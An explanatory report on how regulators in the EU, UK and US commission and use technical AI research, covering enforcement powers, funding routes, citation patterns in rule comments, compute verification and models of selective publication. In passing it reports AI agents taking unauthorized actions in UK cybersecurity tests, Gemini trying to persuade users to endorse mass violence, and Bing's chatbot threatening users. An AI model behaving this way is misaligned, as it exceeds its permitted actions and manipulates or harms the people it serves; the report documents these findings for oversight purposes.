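# Commissioning technical research for AI regulation and enforcement

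## Who commissions technical research for regulators and how it is used

Technical research for AI regulation is the testing and measurement that public authorities use when they write rules for AI or check whether companies follow them. It includes evaluations (structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do), trials of products already on the market, and work on methods, such as ways for outsiders to check a company's claims about its safeguards. Regulators' own staff do part of this research. Much of the rest is commissioned, meaning that a body outside the research team requests the work and pays for some or all of it. That body may be the regulator, but charities, campaign groups and AI companies also pay for a good deal of the research.

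Regulators commission outside research mostly because they are small. Founders Pledge, in *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), argues that the official testing bodies of the EU, the UK and the US need subcontractors or outside experts just to fulfil their basic mandates. Founders Pledge is a charity that funds some of those experts, so it has an interest in making this claim. Still, the American body gets $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), which is very little for examining the products of the world's largest AI developers.

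### Writing a rule and enforcing it

People who write rules need general findings, such as how often current models behave in a harmful way, how bad the harm is, and whether any test detects it reliably. At this stage they have little need to know which company's model did worst. Over four days in July 2026, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions in 122 cybersecurity test runs of AI agents (models that carry out many-step tasks on their own). eWeek reported in *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* that the incidents made compulsory testing before release a more urgent question in Britain. This did not require anyone to show that Anthropic or OpenAI, whose models drove the agents, had broken a law.

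Enforcement means finding out whether a particular firm has broken a rule and acting on it, so the regulator needs proof about that firm's product. Investigators must be able to state which version of the model they tested, when, with what settings, and whether people in the regulator's territory could use that version. They must also tie the model's behaviour to a specific legal duty, and they should expect the company to hire experts to challenge the test. A survey showing that chatbots in general often mislead people would help a legislator a lot but add almost nothing to a case against one developer.

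### The powers that create the demand

The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, creates much of the demand for evidence of the enforcement kind. The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that people can use for many tasks. The most capable of these count as posing "systemic risk", and their makers carry extra duties. The investigative powers sit in a handful of articles, which the Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026:

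- Article 89 covers monitoring. It also gives downstream providers, meaning businesses that build another company's model into their own product, a right to complain to the AI Office, as a legal briefing on Mondaq explains. Civil society groups get no such right from this article, though they can still send in what they have found.
- Under the European Commission's text of *Article 91*, the Commission can demand a developer's technical documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. A scientific panel of independent experts can ask it to make such a request. The AI Office sent out its first requests on 29 August.
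- *Article 92*, in the European Commission's text, allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself. It may do so when the documents have not settled whether the developer complies, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to run the tests and may request access to the model, including its source code.
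- Article 93 deals with corrective measures. In serious cases the Commission can restrict a model's availability in the EU.

A developer that ignores a request, gives misleading answers or obstructs an evaluation risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

Britain and the United States have testing bodies with no comparable powers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes it as the national body for research on advanced AI and for model evaluation. It was set up to inform rule-writing: the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that governments could not make effective policy without understanding the technology better. The government later promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to the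 Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, but has not done so. The society's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that in November 2026 a House of Commons committee found that AISI still depended on companies' voluntary cooperation. The committee asked for a separate statutory regulator to enforce limits that ministers would set with the help of AISI's technical evidence. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on data and AI, had reached a similar view in July, when it criticised testing that was "disconnected from regulatory action", in the words of MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In the government's latest move, at the start of December, the prime minister offered companies AISI's evaluations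 and asked, but did not require, them to be transparent, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which sits inside NIST, the federal standards agency, within the Commerce Department. It owes its existence to an announcement by the Commerce Secretary, the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which turned the earlier US AI Safety Institute into the present centre. In autumn 2026 the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as NIST now lists it; almost everything written about it before then uses CAISI. No statute sets out its duties, and nobody in the federal government or the AI companies has a legal obligation to listen to it, as Transformer pointed out in *Making CAISI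 the AI agency we need*. (Transformer is a news outlet whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, is a philanthropic organisation.)

Congress may put the centre into law. A House committee advanced a bill to do so in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). For now, American models are tested only with their developers' consent. An executive order of 2 June provides for developers to give agencies up to 30 days' early access to their models but expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing, as MeriTalk reported in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The White House finalised the framework for this testing in August but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

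### Three routes from researcher to regulator

Outside research reaches these bodies in three ways. The regulator can buy it under a contract, which specifies the work. A foundation or campaign group can pay for it, usually through a grant for a project that the researchers proposed. Or a civil society group can test a product on its own initiative and hand over what it finds. The usual terms differ a good deal:

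| | Contract from the regulator | Grant from a foundation or campaign group | Own-initiative test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who picks the question | The regulator | The funder picks the topic, the researchers the exact question | The group |
| What access the testers need | Whatever the regulator can order or negotiate, sometimes the model's inner workings | Often the public version; more if the company agrees | The product as any customer gets it |
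| Who owns the result | Usually the regulator | Usually the researchers | The group |
| Who may publish | The regulator, or the contractor with its permission | Usually the researchers | The group, whenever it likes |

The AI Office has put evaluations out to tender, while CAISI gets much of its access by agreement. According to slides that NIST (2026) showed its advisory committee, AI companies grant the centre privileged access to models before and after release, confidential sharing of results, and a waiver of the terms of service so that its staff can try to break through a model's safeguards. Separate research agreements with outside groups such as METR, RAND and SecureBio give it access to private tests.

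The waiver matters for anyone who tests a chatbot uninvited, because a company's terms of service may forbid the probing that a serious safety test requires. A civil society group has no waiver unless the company offers one or the law provides a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for researchers who test in good faith. The group is free to publish, but it often has weaker access and faces more legal risk than a government tester.

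Founders Pledge has published what it paid for, so it can illustrate the grant route. In the first half of 2026 it gave $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research, both non-profit research groups, to test for the AI Office whether AI models manipulate people. The work is partly the regulator's project and partly the charity's, so who may publish what depends on both sets of terms. Founders Pledge also gave $100,000 to a British think tank for polling and press work in defence of the UK's AI safety institutions. That makes it an advocacy funder, a body that pays for research and also campaigns for a policy outcome. An earlier example from outside AI is the non-profit with views on vehicle policy that paid for the road tests that set off the Volkswagen diesel case.

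AI companies also hire outside evaluators, whose findings can reach a regulator in the companies' own documentation. But a company decides how much the evaluators see and, as the Associated Press noted, can choose not to use them.

### One question, from choice to courtroom

Someone has to decide that it is worth asking whether a chatbot manipulates its users. Founders Pledge reports that Google is the only major developer whose published safety framework tracks manipulation as a capability, so a regulator that tested only what companies already measure might never test for it.

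The researchers then have to turn "manipulate" into something they can count. FAR.AI built a test called the Attempt to Persuade Eval and found that Google's Gemini would try to talk users into endorsing mass violence, while refusing the same request when a user made it directly. After FAR.AI told Google, the company built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points, before the AI Office could enforce anything. But the test measures only attempts. Measuring whether anyone changes their mind after talking to the model takes human participants. A legislator might find the rate of attempts alarming enough, but a case alleging harm to users would need more evidence.

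Method also includes recording the test settings. When testers don't record the conditions, the same model can get different scores on the same test. Founders Pledge put $63,000 into a public dashboard for comparable results to address this problem. Such inconsistency is a nuisance in a study of general trends, but it could defeat a case against one company.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) sets out how the Commission gets access to a company's model for testing. Its testers may ask for access to the source code, the model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and the computers that host it, and for the ability to inspect and change the model's state during a conversation. They can be given as much access as the company's own employees have. The Commission may also order the company to switch off logging of the tests. This is sensible because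 a company that could read the investigators' prompts could work out what they suspected and patch those cases first.

If outside experts do the testing, the Commission can pick them through an open call, from a standing list, from the scientific panel or by tender. It must consider their ties to AI companies, including any contracts from at least the previous 12 months. The experts must keep what they learn confidential, and the company being tested may object to an expert if it gives reasons.

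The AI Act requires makers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks. If the experts find that the chatbot often manipulates people, their result is one piece of evidence about whether the company did so adequately, but it does not establish an infringement by itself. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company receives the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets redacted. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file unredacted, except for the authorities' internal papers. In urgent cases, the Commission can act sooner, and even keep a model off the market, if there is prima facie evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage.

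Under these rules, a civil society group that voluntarily gives the Commission material, such as its own test, agrees that the Commission may show it to the company under investigation. The company will then look for flaws in the group's method as hard as it does in the Commission's.

### Steering the agenda and steering the result

Funders can influence research in two ways that are often confused. The first is agenda steering, which is influence over which questions researchers study. Every funder does this, because funding research means choosing what to fund. Founders Pledge chose manipulation as a research topic. The US government also sets priorities. The NIST slides cite a White House plan that calls for the agency to test Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points and to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework for managing AI risk.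 Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, describes an earlier case. At the 2023 workshop that launched the US institute, Oduro asked that all the working groups take up civil society's concerns, such as bias. They did not, and the group on "Society and Technology" became one on "Safety & Security".

Result steering means influencing what studies find or which findings are published. In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer, though NIST still lists new draft guidance from the centre. The Associated Press reports that critics fear officials could alter or mute findings in deference to the industry, but it gives no example of an altered finding. A halt to all assessments hides reassuring results as well as alarming ones, so it distorts the picture less than selective publication would.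 Outsiders cannot check whether officials are withholding all results or choosing which ones to release.

Agenda steering and result steering need different remedies. With agenda steering, each study may be sound. CAISI could measure Chinese models very accurately and the public would still learn nothing about discrimination by American ones. Auditing the studies would not reveal a problem, so the remedies have to come from outside them: more funders with different interests, public money for neglected questions, and openness about how topics are chosen. With result steering, the study or its publication is at fault. The remedies are a plan published before the data come in (preregistration), a contractual right to publish whatever the outcome, and access for others who want to repeat the work. Adding funders does little good if each of them can suppress results it dislikes.

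Choosing a research question is hard to separate from choosing its answer when the funder also influences the method. For example, a company that paid for a manipulation test limited to topics it had already patched would have chosen only the question, but it would also have a fair idea of the answer.

Both kinds of steering can contribute to regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it is supposed to control. This can happen without bribery, because a regulator that depends on companies for information will tend to ask what they are willing to answer. The Society for Computers & Law reported that a House of Lords committee saw a "real and growing" risk of capture in AI. AISI and CAISI are exposed to it because their testing relies on access that companies can withdraw, and NIST describes CAISI as "industry's primary point of contact" in the US government. Article 92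 reduces the exposure by replacing companies' consent to access with a legal order.

The EU's rules do less to limit influence from other funders. When the European Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider the expert's ties to AI companies and earlier appointments by the Commission itself. The rules do not require it to consider money from a foundation that campaigns for stricter regulation. Such funding would appear, if at all, in the declaration of interests that every appointed expert must make.

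## What technical evidence regulators receive and what they lack

Regulators get a good deal of technical evidence without commissioning it. Before issuing a final rule, a US federal agency generally has to publish a proposal, invite written comments from anyone, and consider them. Agencies use a similar procedure to ask for information before drafting a rule. Companies, universities, campaign groups and private citizens reply, many of them citing research.

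Regulatory capture could also happen in AI regulation. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described a form of it called information capture, in which well-resourced participants gain an advantage by submitting large volumes of technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, counted citations to see whether businesses do this in comments on AI.

### Who cites what in comments on AI rules

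The team searched the Federal Register, the US government's journal of rules and notices, and kept 40 dockets (the files for a proposed rule or a request for information) from 10 agencies. Each docket was strongly related to AI and had led to some agency response. Together they had drawn 13,698 comments. The team removed comments shorter than two pages, which were most of them, and copies from mass letter-writing campaigns, leaving 2,664.

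A language model then extracted the citations from each comment. The researchers checked its output against 101 comments they had marked up by hand. The model found 81% to 90% of the hand-marked citations, depending on citation style, and about four in five of its extractions were correct. That is accurate enough to compare groups, as long as the errors don't fall mainly on one of them.

Long comments contain more citations, so raw counts would mislead. The team fitted a negative binomial regression, a standard model for counts that vary a lot, which in simplified form is:

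ln(expected citations) = 1.39 + group effect + 1.26 × ln(length) + organisation effect + docket effect

Length is the word count relative to a typical comment. The last two terms allow for organisations that comment repeatedly and for dockets that attract more citations than others. The group effect is zero for businesses, so a typical business comment has e^1.39, or about 4, citations. The group effect for universities is 0.88, so their comments have e^0.88, or about 2.4, times as many citations as business comments of the same length.

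| Commenter | All citations, relative to business (95% interval) | Research articles, relative to business |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Universities | 2.40 (1.74–3.32) | about 8 |
| Civil society | 2.32 (1.83–2.95) | about 3.4 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 (1.29–3.59) | about 5.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 (1.33–2.08) | no clear difference |
| Individuals | 0.62 (0.48–0.79) | about 0.6 |

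Businesses do not cite large amounts of literature in these dockets. Trade associations cite legal sources about three times as often as businesses do, which suggests that firms leave some of the sourced argument to their associations.

Preprints, papers that have not yet gone through peer review, made up 41.9% of the citations to research, and no group relied on them significantly more than the others. AI researchers routinely share work this way, so agencies receive a lot of research before any reviewer has checked it. Of the 921 different preprints that commenters cited, 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue.

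Only 38 of the 779 commenters made about 55% of all citations to a commenter's own work. They were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it was in preprints, compared with 38.5% for universities.

### Issue advocates and honest brokers

Tran and colleagues interpret these figures using the distinction between issue advocates and honest brokers in Roger Pielke Jr.'s 2007 book *The Honest Broker*. An issue advocate narrows the choice by supplying evidence for one policy, while an honest broker sets out a range of policies with the evidence that bears on each. If an agency were considering compulsory testing of AI models before release, an issue advocate who wanted it would send studies of models failing such tests. An honest broker would also cover voluntary testing and liability law. Pielke also describes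 the science arbiter, who answers factual questions but does not advise on which policy to choose.

The data are not really enough to support this reading, in which civil society groups are honest brokers, universities come close to science arbiters, and businesses are issue advocates. Tran and colleagues did not record which policies each comment favoured, and a campaign group that cites forty sources in support of one policy is still an issue advocate. Their result on self-citation fits better with the other possibility they raise, that these roles belong to individual organisations more than to sectors.

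Citation counts also miss information that only companies have, such as unpublished test results that a developer describes in the body of its comment. The team left out any attachments after the first, some of which were research papers. These omissions matter because respondents to an earlier survey of 115 former US Environmental Protection Agency officials said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations.

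Above all, the counts can't measure influence on the final rule, and many of the 40 dockets have not yet produced a regulation to compare with the comments. In research on other American rules, Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. But Alexander Love examined 854 rules and found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it did not change the binding text. AI companies also have lobbyists and testify to Congress, so they may have less need to cite sources in their comments. The study is evidence against one route to capture but does not rule out others.

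### Laws that ran ahead of the tools

Commenters can only cite existing research, and in 2024 much of the research that new AI rules depended on had not been done. *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) compared what policy documents from the EU, the US and China called for with what researchers could do at the time.

| What the documents asked for | Where | What was missing in 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
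| Training data checked for bias | EU | An agreed technical definition of fairness |
| Protection of personal data | US, China | A reliable way to stop language models from revealing it to a determined user |
| People's control over how AI uses their data | US | A way for outsiders to find out what a model had trained on |
| Notice of very large training runs | EU, US | A way to verify that anyone was training a large model |
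| Evaluation of dangerous models | EU, US | Tests for many of the risks, and assurance that existing tests measured the right thing |
| Prevention of "negative information" | China | Controls that users could not get around |
| Detection of AI-generated content | US | A dependable method for content without a watermark |

Nobody could meet some of these aims, such as guaranteeing that a language model would never leak personal data. Other duties, such as reporting a large training run, were easy for a company to meet but impossible for the regulator to check. A regulator that tries to enforce the first kind of duty will find every company in breach, but it won't detect any breaches of the second kind.

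Reuel and colleagues also pointed to a shortage of experts. Less than 1% of new American AI PhDs went into government, according to 2017 figures, and outside auditors were scarce too. They cited the Boeing 737 MAX, where aviation officials did not fully understand a piece of flight-control software, classed it as low-risk and so did not examine it more closely. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a longer list of gaps, describes how the missing work could help identify where governments need to intervene, judge whether a proposed measure would work, and develop the means to enforce it.

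Part of this list no longer applies, because President Trump revoked the main American document, a 2023 executive order, in January 2025. The EU's duties still apply, but checking companies' claims remains a problem in both America and Europe. In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed 111 American national security professionals. According to Cybersecurity Dive, one of its main findings was that the government cannot verify what the leading AI developers claim. Respondents also worried that the government's dependence on industry expertise leaves it open to capture. These are only informed opinions, but the engineering literature supports the one about verification.

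### Verifying claims about training compute

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. The estimated total is the number of chips multiplied by the running time and by the speed each chip reaches in practice. If each chip manages 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 10,000 chips will pass the threshold in about 29 days.

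The threshold is reliable only if companies report accurate figures. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on self-reported figures and have no independent technical way to check them.

Regulators could use cloud providers' billing records sooner than any other check, because these already show how many chips a customer rented and for how long. But a company that trains in its own data centre has no outside provider to keep such records, and if a company splits a training run between several providers, each has records of only part of it. Software can also recognise AI training from patterns of power and network use. It was right 95% of the time across ten model designs, though nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Electricity use alone is a cruder signal, since a climate simulation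 can use power in much the same way.

The most direct method would be a tamper-resistant meter on the chip. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain counters, but engineers designed them for debugging, and anyone who controls the firmware can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that a proper meter would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough, so if a project began now, the meters would be in wide use some time between 2032 and 2035. Until then the Commission will have to rely mostly on its power to demand documents and to fine companies for misleading answers, which will probably catch careless reporting more often than well-hidden deception.

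### Auditing without full access

Auditors with black-box access can only send a model questions and read its answers. They see what users see, but may not get the evidence they need to test a developer's claims. New powers give the European Commission a legal right to far more of this evidence, but civil society groups still have little access to it.

Access to a model's internals does not guarantee a better audit, however. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a small language model write 600 audit reports on 60 passages from AI policy documents, changing only the evidence supplied with each passage. Some reports drew on quotations and notes about the passage, while others drew on internal readings from a second small model that had processed it. The internal evidence raised the average number of citations per report from 3.9 to 10.1. But human reviewers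 rated these reports 3.25 out of 5 for how well their claims were grounded in the passage, compared with 4.52 for reports based on quotations and notes.

Yoo then gave the auditing model internal evidence from the wrong passage without telling it. The model still cited an average of 9.7 items per report. In 39 of the 60 cases, the report was largely correct about the policy but relied heavily on irrelevant evidence, and only three of those 39 reports included a warning that the evidence was weak. Reports that had both the quotations and the right internal evidence did best. They were about as well grounded as those with quotations alone, and reviewers found them slightly more useful.

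This evidence is narrow. The models were small and the answers were in the passages, so internal readings could add little. Such readings could be far more useful in finding behaviour that a model hides from its testers. Still, a regulator that commissions such an audit should pay someone to check that the internal evidence bears on the conclusions.

### What specialists would fund

Regulators and charities with limited budgets have to decide which gaps to work on. To help them choose, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security research (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025, *Expert Survey*). Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 responded, each rating about ten areas on average because the survey encouraged them to stick to what they knew.

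Respondents rated each area from 1 to 5 for importance and for tractability. An area was important if solving the problem would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage), and tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The researchers multiplied the two average ratings to get a score out of 25. They dropped 29 areas with too few ratings and ranked the other 76.

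| Rank | Research area | Score | Number of raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| 2 | Tests of abilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 20.22 | 3 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 20.19 | 4 |
| 4 | Monitoring of AI agents | 19.70 | 9 |
| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 19.13 | 4 |
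| 6 | Detecting hidden abilities | 18.59 | 16 |
| 49 | Monitoring and verification built into hardware | 12.50 | 6–7 |
| 74 | Double descent (why very large networks can still generalise well) | 6.67 | 3 |
| 75 | Hidden biases of training algorithms | 6.22 | 3 |
| 76 | The mathematics of how training finds good solutions | 4.67 | 3 |

The broad pattern, with practical testing near the top and basic theory at the bottom, is believable, but the exact order is much less reliable. If one of the three people who rated the importance of the top area had given it 4 instead of 5, it would have fallen to third. The result for hidden abilities is more reliable, with 16 raters who largely agreed. Hardware verification, which would help with the compute problem, ranked in the lower half, but its raters disagreed sharply.

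O'Brien and colleagues mostly invited people who had written papers in the areas on the list. They did not set out to poll regulators, enforcement lawyers or people harmed by AI, and only one respondent gave government as a main affiliation. All but one of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable, roughly as one would expect when researchers are asked whether more money would help their own field.

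The survey excluded every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy because they received too few ratings. Accountability included auditing mechanisms and automated compliance checks, so the survey has no score for some of the work regulators need most. Its definition of severe harm would probably have lowered the scores for fairness and privacy even with enough ratings, because discrimination and data leaks can harm many people without causing a hundred deaths.

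Several areas scored high on importance but low on tractability, including model access controls and the security of the AI hardware and software supply chain. These may need larger, longer programmes than a charity usually pays for. *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, a separate ranking by the security company Irregular, also found that many of the most important priorities were among the hardest to carry out.

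### Whether to regulate before the evidence is in

In *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued that evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". They warned that major legislation passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave a similar reason that year for vetoing SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced models.

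Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that the existing evidence is not a fair sample of the risks. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Open prejudice in a chatbot is also much easier to measure than subtle bias. And a clean record is weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen. The space shuttle *Challenger* launched successfully nine times before the launch that destroyed it. A government that insists on strong evidence will therefore neglect risks that are hard to measure or have not yet caused harm.

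Casper and colleagues' other argument is that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation, and that the same could happen with AI. They note that five of the seventeen people who wrote the 2024 article had company ties that it did not disclose, including a vice president at Meta and founders of several AI firms. That was a failing, though the group's 2025 version in *Science* did list company ties. But the history shows only that people can abuse a demand for evidence, not that the demand is wrong or that this group made it in bad faith.

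The reply distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. Banning a use is substantive regulation, while requiring developers to register large models, report incidents or let outsiders assess risks is process regulation. A lack of evidence can justify delaying a ban, but it is a reason to introduce reporting duties sooner, because the reports would provide some of the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures that help produce evidence. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had adopted 14 of them at least in part, and the UK had adopted one, its AI safety institute.

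The two positions are fairly close. The 2024 article set a high standard of evidence only for highly committal policy, and a duty to report incidents hardly counts as that. By 2025 Bommasani's group was itself recommending that governments encourage testing before release, require more disclosure, protect independent researchers and help scientists reach consensus, according to *Top Scholars Call for Evidence Based Approach to AI Policy* from Stanford HAI, the institute where he works. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom requested after his veto, counts modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as evidence, alongside harms that have already occurred. By that standard, the unauthorized actions that Britain's AISI recorded in July 2026 are evidence even though they happened in tests.

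The remaining dispute is mostly about the drawbacks of process rules. Casper and colleagues accept that a registration duty could leave some companies doing more paperwork than the regulator intended, but call this downside "practically negligible". Reuel and colleagues warn that badly designed registration and disclosure duties could burden research, favour large companies over small ones and still fail to make products safe. Much depends on whether anyone can check the paperwork, because a compute report that no regulator can verify does little to stop a dishonest company and still takes up honest companies' time.

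## Models of how selective funding distorts honest research

Accurate reports can mislead a regulator if somebody has chosen which ones it sees. Economists and philosophers of science have built small mathematical models of how this works when every researcher is honest. The models can't be used to estimate how often this happens, but they help identify what a funder needs to mislead people and which remedies would make that harder.

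### Publishing only the convenient studies

Suppose a chatbot fails a safety test 10% of the time, and each study of it runs 20 independent trials. The average study will find two failures, but chance spreads the results out. The probability that a study finds exactly x failures is

P(x) = C(20, x) × 0.1^x × 0.9^(20 − x)

where C(20, x) is the number of ways to choose which x of the 20 trials fail. For four failures this gives 4,845 × 0.0001 × 0.185, or 9.0%. Now suppose that a campaigner who wants the chatbot banned publishes only studies with four or more failures, while the company that makes it publishes only those with at most one.

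| Failures in 20 trials | Share of studies | Who publishes them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.2% | The company |
| 1 | 27.0% | The company |
| 2 | 28.5% | Nobody |
| 3 | 19.0% | Nobody |
| 4 | 9.0% | The campaigner |
| 5 | 3.2% | The campaigner |
| 6 or more | 1.1% | The campaigner |

The campaigner releases about 13% of its studies and the company about 39%. To find the average result in each set, multiply each number of failures by its probability, add these up, and divide by the share released:

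- Campaigner: (4 × 0.0898 + 5 × 0.0319 + 6 × 0.0089 + …) ÷ 0.133 = 4.43 failures per study, or about 22%
- Company: (0 × 0.1216 + 1 × 0.2702) ÷ 0.392 = 0.69 failures per study, or about 3.4%

An auditor would find nothing wrong with any individual published study. Running more studies doesn't correct the bias either. If the campaigner runs 100 studies, it can expect to publish 13, with about 58 failures in 260 trials. The usual 95% interval for the failure rate would then run from about 17% to 27%, so the evidence would look solid even though the interval excludes the true rate.

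A reader who knew that the campaigner had run 100 studies could catch the problem. If the chatbot really failed 22% of the time, about 67 of the 100 studies would have had four or more failures. Only 13 did, as expected with a failure rate of 10%. A full register of studies would therefore help even if the unpublished results stayed secret, as long as the reader could guess the rule for publishing.

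Larger studies would also help. With 200 trials instead of 20, only about 1 study in 60,000 would find a failure rate of 20% or more, and fewer than 1 in 100 would find 5% or less. The campaigner could lower its threshold and publish the 14% of studies with the highest failure rates, but the average rate in those studies would be only about 13%.

Rival funders' biases cancel out only by chance. If the campaigner and the company each run 100 studies, their combined published results give a failure rate of 8.2%, which is close to the true rate. If the company can afford 500 studies to the campaigner's 100, the combined rate drops to 4.6%.

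### A propagandist among honest scientists

Picking convenient results out of other people's research is often cheaper than funding new research. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, modelled both methods, using the American tobacco industry as their example. In 1954 an industry committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised the research favourable to smoking.

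In the model, scientists compare an old medical treatment with a new one. Everyone knows that the old one works half the time. The new one works slightly more often, with probability 0.5 + ε, but the scientists know only that its success rate is either 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε. Each of them starts with a random credence, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely they think it is that the new treatment is better. A round of the simulation then goes like this:

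1. Scientists with a credence above 0.5 try the new treatment n times and count the successes. The others stick with the old treatment and produce no evidence about the new one.
2. Scientists share their results with their neighbours in a network and update their credences.
3. Policymakers, who do no research and start out sceptical, hear the results of k of the K scientists.
4. A propagandist looks through all the scientists' results and sends the policymakers every one in which the new treatment worked less than half the time.
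5. The policymakers update on everything they have received from both sources.

Everyone updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a credence of 0.25 means odds of 1 to 3. After a study with s successes in n trials,

new odds = old odds × [(0.5 + ε) ÷ (0.5 − ε)]^(2s − n)

With ε = 0.05 and studies of 10 trials, six successes multiply the odds by 1.49, which raises a credence of 0.25 to 0.33. Four successes divide the odds by 1.49, which lowers it from 0.25 to 0.18. This is the right way to learn from a fair sample of studies, but the propagandist has made the sample unfair.

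Weatherall and colleagues describe the result as a tug of war between scientists and industry. A simplified version follows from the formula above. If all K scientists are testing the new treatment, the exponents that a policymaker receives in one round add up, on average, to

2nεk − K × Σ (n − 2x) P(x), summed over every x below n/2

where P(x) is the probability of x successes in a study. The scientists' push comes before the minus sign and the propagandist's pull after it. When the total is positive, policymakers drift towards the truth, and when it is negative they drift away from it. With 20 scientists and a true success rate of 55%, the formula gives these figures:

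| Trials per study | Studies that favour the wrong treatment | Propagandist's pull | Push from each scientist consulted | Scientists a policymaker must consult |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% | 15.8 | 1 | 16 of 20 |
| 20 | 25% | 18.7 | 2 | 10 of 20 |
| 100 | 13% | 16.3 | 10 | 2 of 20 |

Increasing the size of each study from 10 to 100 trials hardly weakens the propagandist, because misleading results become rarer but each one is more convincing. The larger studies help because each honest study provides ten times as much evidence for the truth. With far larger studies, misleading results almost disappear and the propagandist has nothing to send.

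These figures leave out runs of luck and the early rounds, when some scientists are still using the old treatment. The full simulations, averaged over 1,000 runs for each setting, showed the same pattern. Policymakers lagged a little behind the scientists but ended up with accurate beliefs when there was no propagandist. A propagandist could make them nearly certain of the wrong answer while every scientist was more than 99% sure of the right one. Larger studies and a bigger difference between the treatments protected policymakers.

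The simulations represent trust only as the share of scientists policymakers consult. The weight policymakers give to a scientist's word is fixed, and they believe the propagandist's reports as readily as anyone else's. Consulting more scientists always helped. Adding scientists to the field often did harm if policymakers still consulted the same number, because the extra researchers produced more misleading results for the propagandist to find.

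In a second version, the propagandist pays for its own trials, using the same methods as the scientists, and hides the results it dislikes. Its best plan is to split the budget into the smallest studies others will accept. If it can afford 1,000 trials, a single large study will almost certainly favour the new treatment and leave it with nothing to publish, while a thousand studies of one patient each would give it about 450 reports of failure.

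Weatherall and colleagues argue that selectively sharing other people's results is often a better strategy for industry than funding research, especially in a large field with small studies. It costs little, and nobody can dismiss the research as industry-funded. Anyone who submits a public comment to an agency on AI rules can likewise cite only the convenient part of a large literature. Checking who paid for each cited study would not reveal the bias, because the commenter may not have paid for any of them.

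A regulator can't solve this by hearing one study from each side either. In another set of simulations, a well-meaning journalist replaced the propagandist and always reported one result favouring each treatment. Policymakers still moved towards the truth, but in many settings much more slowly than if the journalist had picked two results at random.

The model's results support spending a fixed budget on a few large studies. When the simulated scientists shared 100 trials per round, policymakers did worse the more thinly those trials were spread. Where small studies are unavoidable, researchers can pool them before publication so that nobody can single out a misleading result.

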